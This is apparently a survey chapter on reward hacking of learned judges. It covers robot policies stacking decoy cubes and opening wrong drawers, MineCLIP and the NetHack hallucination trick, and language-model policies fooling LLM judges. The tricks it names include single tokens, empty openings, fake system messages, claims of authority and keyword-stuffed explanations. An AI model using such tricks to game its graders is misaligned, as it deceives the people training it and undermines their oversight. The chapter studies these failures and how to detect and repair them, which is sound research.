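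The robot had to stack a bright red target cube and leave a decoy cube alone. The decoy was either blue or almost the same red as the target. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It chose a cube largely by position, so stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often.

With the near-red decoy, Robometer's score depended more on where the cube had come from than on which cube it was. Stacks from the first position averaged 0.55 with the target and 0.52 with the decoy, while stacks from the second position averaged 0.73 with the target and 0.67 with the decoy. If the target is in the first position, the robot can raise its score from 0.55 to 0.67 by stacking the decoy from the second position instead. If the target is in the second position, stacking the target scores higher. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted exploitation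 only in the first arrangement.

They also predicted none in a third arrangement, which again had the target in the first position but alternated the decoy between near-red and blue. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy at only about 0.15. The policy chose one position for both decoys, so going to the second position raised the reward with the near-red decoy but lowered it by far more with the blue one.

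All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts over three Robometer runs, while training on the true reward eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero under Robometer, and success rose to 88% and 84%. The third result is the most informative, because applying the tilt separately to each decoy would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red one. Mixing in an easily recognized decoy was enough to stop the policy from making an error that the judge still made.

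These results also help explain why Liang and colleagues had a more favourable experience than *CriticHack* reports. Robometer can tell a blue cube from a red one, but it has trouble with two near-identical cubes or two drawers of one cabinet, where telling them apart depends on a small difference in colour or on position.

Luo and colleagues also ran a larger number of smaller experiments with the selector described earlier, which chooses among 24 fixed sets of random numbers. Wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of 29 settings, and which settings these were depended heavily on the judge. On the drawer task, the failures rose in all five runs with Robometer and in none of six with LIV, a model that compares the last frame with the instruction. On the stacking task with LIV, they rose in all four runs with the blue decoy and in none with the near-red one. With Robometer, they rose in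 two of five runs with the near-red decoy and in none with the blue one. A wrong-object failure is therefore not automatically rewarded, and a decoy that exposes one judge's weakness may not expose another's.

### A check that needs only the starting policy

The predictions suggest a test to run before training. The experimenter collects attempts from the starting policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the judge. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. In the experiments, the test took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. With a physical robot, a person could label the test videos by hand.

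The table compares the check with the results. The competing attempts are all attempts for the drawer task and only the correct stacks for the stacking task. The drawer rows marked "second policy" cover runs that started from the policy with earlier reward training.

| Task | Judge | Average score, wrong-object failures | Average score, competing attempts | Wrong-object failures before and after |
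|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
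| Stacking, target first, both decoys | Robometer | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

The check's prediction was right in all seven cases and in two tests of a repaired reward. The researchers had made the prediction before training in all nine except the two drawer studies with plain Robometer.

That is a good record, though all nine studies use one of two tasks and eight use a version of Robometer. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. The gap was 0.36 for the second drawer policy, where failures rose by about 4 points, and 0.12 in the stacking task, where they rose by 48.

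The check also requires someone to know which failure to look for and to work out what that failure competes with. In the stacking task, this took careful study of the policy. The sample will not include failures that the starting policy never produces. Because the check compares averages, it could also miss a rare failure with a very high score, which strong optimization would eventually favour.

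### Putting the other objects back

When the check gives a warning, the reward has to change, because the failures grow along with the successes even if training is gentler. Luo and colleagues tried two ways of changing the reward.

In the first, they trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts with simulator labels and used its estimate of success as the reward. The classifier gave the second starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all attempts. Over six runs, successes rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's raised successes by 15.5 points, so adding Robometer had no measurable benefit. But the classifier works for only one task, and it needs the kind of labels that a general judge is supposed to make unnecessary.

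The second method needs no labels. A wrong-object failure gets its score by moving an object that the instruction does not name. After each simulated attempt, the researchers re-rendered the eight moments shown to the judge with every unnamed object back in its starting position, leaving the robot and the named object as they were. Robometer then scored the new pictures with the original instruction. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new pictures showed its arm pulling at nothing, with all the drawers in their original places.

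On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this cut the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. After training, successes were up by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where plain Robometer had led to 69% wrong-object stacks, three runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the plain Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

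Two controls support the explanation. When the researchers rendered the scenes again without putting anything back, the stacking policies still ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks out of 128, so the second rendering was not what helped. They also tried a simpler rule that cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. The drawer policy's successes then fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the original 88 had also nudged another drawer.

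The method requires a simulator that can move the objects back and a list of the objects that each instruction names. With that access, a programmer can often compute success directly, as the control runs did, so the method is more useful for tasks where success is hard to define in code but the relevant objects are easy to list.

Re-rendering removes the reward for disturbing other objects, but it also removes any chance of a penalty for doing so. If the robot stacks the right cube and knocks over a cup, the cup is upright in every picture the judge receives. This did no visible harm in the drawer task, since the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points, about the same as under true completion.

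### Minecraft agents and the animal in view

In the drawer task, the judges recognized the right action and missed which object it involved. An earlier judge for the video game Minecraft had nearly the opposite weakness. MineCLIP is a CLIP-type model trained on narrated YouTube videos of the game. It compares the last 16 frames of the agent's view with the task sentence and with a list of other sentences. The reward is

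$$r_t=\max\left(P_t-\frac{1}{N},\,0\right)$$

where $P_t$ is the probability assigned to the task sentence and $N$ is the number of sentences. An agent is paid only when the task sentence does better than chance.

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is in the picture, almost regardless of what the agent is doing. Agents trained with it still milked a cow in 84% of attempts and defeated a spider, which attacks on its own, in 83%. Hunting was much harder because the animals run away once hit. Agents succeeded in 28.5% of attempts for sheep, 11.6% for cows, 1.5% for pigs and zero for chickens.

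The agent trained to hunt chickens kept looking at the sky. Jiang and colleagues infer that the sky earned a high reward, and they blame training videos whose narration did not match the footage. This is probably exploitation, but it differs from rewarding an agent for looking at its target, since the agent can earn the reward with no chicken in view. The low success rates for the other animals may simply reflect poor guidance. If the score is equally high at any distance, an agent has no reason to chase a cow, and failing for that reason is not exploitation.

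Their own judge, CLIP4MC, makes the score depend on how large the target appears, as a stand-in for progress. CLIP-type models learn from matching and mismatched pairs of video and text. During training, Jiang and colleagues sometimes swapped the matching video for a mismatched one if the target looked small in it, with probability

$$P_{\text{swap}}=P_{\max}\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{target area}}{\tau\cdot\text{image area}}\right)$$

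With $P_{\max}$ set to 0.5, a target that fills half of the threshold share $\tau$ is swapped a quarter of the time, and one above the threshold is never swapped. The model therefore learns to give distant targets lower scores. The correlation between reward and the rescaled size of a cow in the picture rose from 0.62 with the original MineCLIP to 0.81.

Success in the hunts rose to between 26% for chickens and 46% for sheep. Some of the gain came from cleaner training videos, since MineCLIP retrained on them already reached 15% for chickens, though results varied widely over four runs. The improved score still measures closeness to the animal, not whether the agent has caught it, so an agent that followed a cow closely without ever striking it would presumably score well. The agents could also earn the game's own reward for finishing a task, which such an agent would miss.

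### The hallucinated Oracle

Treating a reward that comes from the game itself as the true one can be a mistake, as a case from the dungeon game NetHack shows. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave the language model Llama 2 70B pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens," and had it choose the one that reflected better play. A smaller network learned from these choices to score each message, and it stayed fixed while an agent trained on its scores. The score shrank each time the same message recurred within a game, which made it harder to collect reward by repeating one event.

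Agents trained only on these preferences achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the game score itself. They also killed more monsters and survived longer. Another task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. The environment gives 50 points for completing this task and nothing before that. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. An agent trained on both the preference score and the environment's reward completed it in about 30% of games.

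However, the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures, so the agent then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to stay alive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle, when the environment registered the task as complete.

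The environment's completion check failed here. It tested whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, and any monster could when the agent was hallucinating. The language model's preferences were not used to decide whether the Oracle had been found, so the agent did not fool the judge as the drawer robot did. Training on the preference score seems to have given the agent the skills that the trick required, such as staying alive and fighting monsters.

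Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that lead to good behaviour separately produce bad behaviour when an agent trains on both. The evidence for that description is mixed. An agent trained only on the environment's reward did not discover the trick, but it also made no useful progress on the task. The completion check was flawed from the beginning, and a more skilful agent could reach the flaw. It would be just as accurate to say that the language model's reward made the agent skilful enough to exploit the environment's reward.

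An experimenter who had used the completion check as the true reward would have recorded a 30% success rate without noticing a problem. A measurement is trustworthy when the agent cannot change it without doing the task. The drawer simulator measures how far a drawer has moved, which does not depend on how the scene looks. When Klissarov and colleagues counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, agents trained with Motif still performed well, though their success rate was lower.

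With a reworded prompt for the language model that meant nearly the same thing, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The new prompt changed which messages the model preferred, which changed the score and therefore the skills the agent learned, but the completion check remained just as vulnerable.

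## Answers and reports written for a chat-model judge

A language model can exploit its judge's flaws much more easily than the NetHack agent exploited the flaw in the completion check, because it writes the whole answer itself. Some undeserved scores go to answers with almost no content, such as a punctuation mark, a heading with nothing under it or a page of random characters. Others go to answers that are fluent, confident and wrong.

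The same empty answer can earn a reward on almost any question, even though a person can spot it immediately. A fluent wrong answer looks like a good one until someone checks it. The experiments on empty answers mostly used judges that were also given the correct answer, while fluent wrong answers turned up mainly with reference-free judges. This may be because a judge that knows the correct number is 41 can easily reject 31, but has nothing to compare when an answer contains no number.

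### Answers with almost no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across empty answers by accident while training a policy. Their judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared each answer with the correct one. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only the opening words of a solution, which the judge kept accepting.

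The researchers then submitted ten such replies to a range of judges. The replies were punctuation marks, a blank space and opening phrases in several languages, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table shows the results on one of their five benchmarks, a set of factual and commonsense questions.

| Judge | Average FPR over the ten replies | FPR for the most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
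| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do far better. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 tricks on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026. It accepted only two, one on 1.5% of the 471 maths problems and the other on 0.4%. But the model that accepted a lone brace on 85% of the same problems is also from 2026.

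A policy will not necessarily exploit a judge that has a high FPR on such replies. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a two-stage check. A program first compared the policy's answer with the correct one. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters then checked the answers the program rejected, because the program missed many correct answers in unusual formats. The paper used this judge both in its original form and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of the judge's own correct grading.

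Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on answers that the program had not accepted. It recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. The original judge nevertheless produced the better policy, which averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge reached 55.6% at its best checkpoint. After about 450 steps its reward jumped while its true success rate collapsed, and it was submitting single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text.

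The same judge failed on a second set of maths problems and on science questions. On a benchmark of graduate-level science, the policy scored 36.4% before training, 35.9% after training with the fine-tuned judge, and 41.4% after training with the program alone. These experiments had GPT-4o regrade 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and used the result as the true success rate. GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. If it also accepted some of the empty ones, as it did in the tests of Zhao and colleagues, the real gap was larger than the reported one.

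When Huang, Zeng and colleagues submitted tricks directly to the original judge, it accepted answers made of symbols on 24% of problems, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge. They suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge.

### Which trick a policy takes up first

The exposure that Lyu and colleagues use to predict a policy's first trick is a simple product. If a policy writes $N$ answers per training step, a share $\hat p$ of them use the trick, and the judge accepts the trick at a rate of FPR, then

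$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\text{FPR}$$

A trick's exposure is its expected number of rewarded uses per step at the start of training. A trick that appears in 2% of a step's 256 answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

To test whether exposure predicts exploitation, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems that have whole-number answers. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 answers per step. They used seven judges, ranging from 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters, and gave each one the correct answer. The true reward came from a program that the policy could not access.

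The 14 tricks appeared in only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the exposure would have been below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the tricks before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The doses rotated across three versions of the policy, so that each trick received each dose once. This changed the policy's tendency to use a trick while a judge's FPR for that trick stayed the same.

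Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, three versions of the policy, and hard or easy problems. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted tricks. The researchers counted a trick as exploited when, at two checks in a row, the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level.

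The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 runs with planted tricks. In all 12, the first trick whose use rose sharply was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and was the policy's most frequent trick in only 2. Without planted tricks, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

Planted tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than ordinary training data would contain. In each of six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one trick and either FPR or frequency pointed to the other. The table shows one run for each of the three pairs.

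| Judge | Trick | Share of starting answers | FPR | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof, without the proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening phrase | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof, without the proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
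| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Before training, the researchers correctly predicted how all six runs would go, including roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, a trick had usually been rewarded a few hundred times before its use rose sharply, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time until that rise.

The role of exposure also suggests that patching a judge against one trick delays exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the trick that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different one instead, with a delay of only 10 and 20 steps. In two other runs, they blocked the trick with the highest false-positive rate, which was not the one the policy had exploited, and the policy exploited the same trick as before.

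These results help explain why Huang, Zeng and colleagues' more accurate judge was the one that failed. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an opening phrase on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Both judges had the same starting policies, so exposure was much higher with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned judge was also more accurate overall, at 0.979 against 0.933, but accuracy was measured on the policy's ordinary answers, which contain almost no tricks.

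Fine-tuning may not be the only cause. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the maths problem, while the original judge's contained only the two answers to compare and an instruction to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question makes judges much harder to fool with empty replies. Neither group trained policies against both judges using the same prompt, so their results don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of fine-tuning.

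The policies of Huang, Zeng and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues found empty answers without any planting. Part of the reason could be the number of attempts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues generated 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. At the natural rate of one trick in about 9,200 answers, batches of that size would average nearly one trick per step, while the smaller batches would average one every 36 steps. The comparison is rough because the policies also differed, but it suggests that 300 steps without the trick taking hold in a small experiment are weak evidence about a large training run.

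### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, each of which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, tricks with an exposure of up to 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted 14.7% of the tricks in both sets, so they were no more lenient on the hard problems.

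The difference arises because GRPO gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge accepts few others in its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the policy's answers, a trick that it accepts only some of the time earns an average advantage proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. At those rates, a trick with a false-positive rate of 60% would have a normalized advantage of about 0.96 on hard problems and −0.08 on easy ones. By the rule for weak optimization, training would spread the trick on hard problems and slowly remove it on easy ones.

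Multiplying this advantage by the trick's starting frequency gave a slightly better forecast than exposure alone. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it separated exploited tricks from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for FPR. In one run with a blocked trick, exposure had predicted the wrong successor. The judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for an average answer, so the policy gained almost nothing by using it.

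The two sets of problems differed in source as well as difficulty. The evidence also covers only one small policy and 14 known tricks, and a larger policy might find others.

### Wrong facts stay put, but style spreads

On school maths problems, Wang's policies exploited reference-free judges by writing fluent solutions that contained an ordinary mistake. Wang found no token-level tricks. For training, it matters whether a policy rewarded for a mistake on one problem learns to make it on others.

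Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters on short factual questions in 814 runs. The policies could answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

When a policy learns which wrong answers its judge rewards, the effect hardly carries over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded the wrong answers of the policy trained on it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built an artificial judge that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After a policy was trained on it, this judge accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, as expected by chance.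 The policy had memorised which wrong answer the judge would accept for each question.

Changes in the form of answers did carry over to new questions. When a judge rewarded long answers, policies wrote longer answers to these questions in all eight runs. Such changes are not always harmful. One Llama policy began to answer in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became correct.

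A judge's mistake about a whole category of questions can also carry over to new questions in that category. With a strict cut-off, one judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The Llama policy then answered "I don't know" to 98% of held-out questions about such capitals that it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, it gave the correct capital for 94% of them. The judge's errors here are false negatives, but like the long answers, they show that a policy can carry over only what it can recognise in a new question or in its own text.

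An empty answer fits any question, so a policy that first earns a reward for one on a particular problem can reuse it on others. This agrees with the small-network experiment of Li and colleagues. It may also explain why empty answers can take over an entire training run, while a wrong fact remains a local error.

### Answers that earn credit for style or for partial work

Some undeserved scores go to answers that are neither empty nor simply wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge that scored each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. For each bias, a second prompt added half a point if the answer showed a particular feature: favoured words, a fixed format, blessings or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each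 bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

In six of the eight settings, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The policy needed 116 steps to exploit favoured words on the instruction task, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues link these delays to how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers early in training. Good answers were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favoured words, so training on answer quality also reinforced the words. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training on quality discouraged it.

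The policy never exploited the bias toward blessings on the instruction task or the bias toward the fixed format on the health task. The researchers suspect low exposure, meaning that the policy produced these features too rarely. How easily a policy can produce a feature also matters. When asked directly, the policy produced the required format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and its use of the format grew more slowly once exploitation began.

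The damage depended on the bias. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Training with the bias towards favoured words still raised the score to 44.4, but by less than training without a bias. The score without the bonus is also a language model's judgment, though. Because the researchers added the biases by hand, the experiment shows how a policy finds a bias but not how often real judges have one.

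Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for errors that a real judge already makes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the much more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, three frontier models regraded the answers. The researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check and measured what share all three models rejected.

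With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no rise. Part of such a rise could occur because the policy runs out of criteria it can actually meet, so the judge's random errors make up more of the new credits. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on an independent health benchmark after step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

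The wrongly credited answers usually contained something relevant. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. For example, the judge might give full credit to an answer that stated only a drug's dose when the criterion also required its main side effect. In another 35%, the judge credited a claim or a reason that the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted something on a related topic in place of the exact point. These proportions differed little over training or between the two judges, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many such errors.

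Even after training with a strong judge, models that judged overall quality preferred the untrained policy's answers, although models that graded by rubric preferred the trained policy's. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out part of what a good answer needs.

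### Rules and judges in questions about images

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports hacking in up to 48.1% of a vision-language model's answers, but that figure comes from training on a badly written reward in code, with no judge involved.

In the main task, a policy sees an image with a question and has to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward rule checks for refusal phrases. It gives 3 for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it, and 1.5 for answering a harmless request and −1.5 for refusing it. The main training set had 415 harmless and 234 risky requests, so a policy that refused everything would have averaged about 0.12, and one that answered everything about −0.12. A penalty of 0.01 per word also favoured short replies. A policy that struggled to tell the two types apart could therefore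 earn more by refusing than by answering, and the trained policies refused too often.

Two further rules were meant to improve on this. One also rewarded overlap with the words of a reference answer. The other added points for naming objects in the image and a penalty for words found in neither the reference answer nor the list of objects. The table gives the share of answers after training that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as hacking.

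| Reward, all written as rules | 2B policy | 4B policy | 8B policy | 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With overlap with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With named objects as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Rewarding policies for naming objects made the problem slightly worse at every policy size, presumably because a policy can list objects without using them to answer the question. Larger policies hacked less often, but these rewards are rule-based, so the figures don't show how a policy's strength affects its exploitation of a judge.

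Only one comparison used a model to judge answers during training. On questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-235B judged whether each answer was based on what the image showed, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that a reliable judge of visual evidence reduces hacking while word matching increases it. However, the two results come from different tasks, so the type of check was not the only difference. The same model also decided which answers counted as hacking, so if the policy learned to exploit a weakness in it, the final count would miss that exploitation.

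### Explanations in the judge's own vocabulary

A judge can also grade an agent's explanation of its decision, so the agent can raise its score without making better decisions. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case from a system that reviews contracts and compliance documents. One language model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt and kept the versions that scored best, without using reinforcement learning or changing the weights.

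A judge that compared the agent's reasons with those of a human reviewer gave a lot of weight to certain terms. The optimizer added an instruction to start every explanation with a fixed passage full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding actual defects did not change. The experiment of Wang, Hao and colleagues also involved favoured words, but there the preference had been planted.

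The example shows the kind of failure that can occur, but its numbers are weak evidence. The compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each, and Wahi ran each test only once. The two pass rates, 23.1% and 80.0%, probably come from different sets of cases, because no single number of cases below 20 gives both.

The same weakness can affect reports on longer tasks because, according to *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges pass more failed attempts when they read the agent's own account of its work.

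Wahi's paper also reports a second problem that is easy to confuse with the contract case. In this test, the optimizer adjusted the judge's prompt so that its ratings of code quality would match reference scores. The judge agreed exactly with human scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The prompt had overfitted to a small sample, and no policy had exploited the judge.

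Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. If the 15 tuning directories were the ones the engineers scored, the judge matched the labels on 12 of those (80%) and about 16 of the other 39 (41%). Some of the drop may therefore reflect errors in the language model's labels.

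## Whether stronger policies exploit judges more

Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspected that one judge went unexploited because their maths policy was too weak. If so, a stronger policy could have exploited it. But a stronger policy also solves more problems correctly, so it has less reward to gain by tricking the judge. Experiments support both expectations, partly because researchers mean different things by a strong policy.

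### Five kinds of strength

A policy can be stronger because it has more parameters, starts with more skill, trains for longer, chooses from more samples or controls its actions more finely. These factors affect different parts of the exponential tilt. Starting skill determines $\pi_0$, how often the policy produces each behaviour before training. Extra parameters probably matter mostly by raising starting skill. Longer training acts roughly like a larger $1/\beta$. Picking the best of many samples also adds optimization pressure, without changing the policy.

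Finer control lets a policy produce behaviours that previously had zero probability. A drawer-closing robot that can place its arm only to within 20 cm will rarely cover a narrow gap with it. One accurate to 1 cm could cover the gap every time, although it could also close the drawer more reliably.

These kinds of strength can have opposite effects on the same failure. A policy that starts with more skill has a higher average score, which a failure has to beat under weak optimization. More optimization pressure favours whatever scores highest, even a rare failure.

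### Sudden drops in true reward

In earlier experiments that Wang cites, researchers trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards, none of which came from a pretrained judge. They varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could choose its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one. In some cases, once capability passed a threshold, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward fell sharply.

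A made-up example shows how a small gain in skill can lead an agent to exploit its judge. Suppose an agent that does its task properly gets an average judge score of 0.8 and an equal true reward. A trick scores 0.9 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its true reward is always 0. If the agent succeeds at the trick with probability $q$, the trick scores higher on average when $0.9q>0.8$, which means $q$ above about 0.89. An agent with $q=0.85$ would average 0.77 from the trick and have no reason to switch. An agent with $q=0.92$ would average 0.83, and enough training would move it to the trick entirely. Its true reward would then fall from 0.8 to 0, and a developer who had tested only the less skilful agent would have had no warning.

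The example assumes that the extra skill helps only with the trick. If the skill also raised the score for doing the task to 0.95, the policy would never gain by using the trick, which scores at most 0.9. Under heavy optimization, the effect of a policy's strength therefore depends on whether the best trick it can perform outscores its best honest attempt.

### How true reward rises and falls

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its judges were reward models, language models fine-tuned on comparisons between answers to output a single score. Because human comparisons are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the large model's 100,000 comparisons.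 A 1.2-billion-parameter policy then optimized the score of one smaller model, while the large model's score served as the true reward. The true reward is scaled so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from ordinary sampling has an exact formula:

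$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 16 answers gives 1.8, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the KL penalty in the tilt, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimization reduces it.

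For best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$ with a gain of 1.25. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at $d=5$, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers, so in this example best-of-$n$ would in practice never do worse than the starting policy.

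Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Its curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The table shows the curve for $\alpha=1$ and two illustrative values of $\beta$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True gain, $\beta=0.5$ | True gain, $\beta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
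| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

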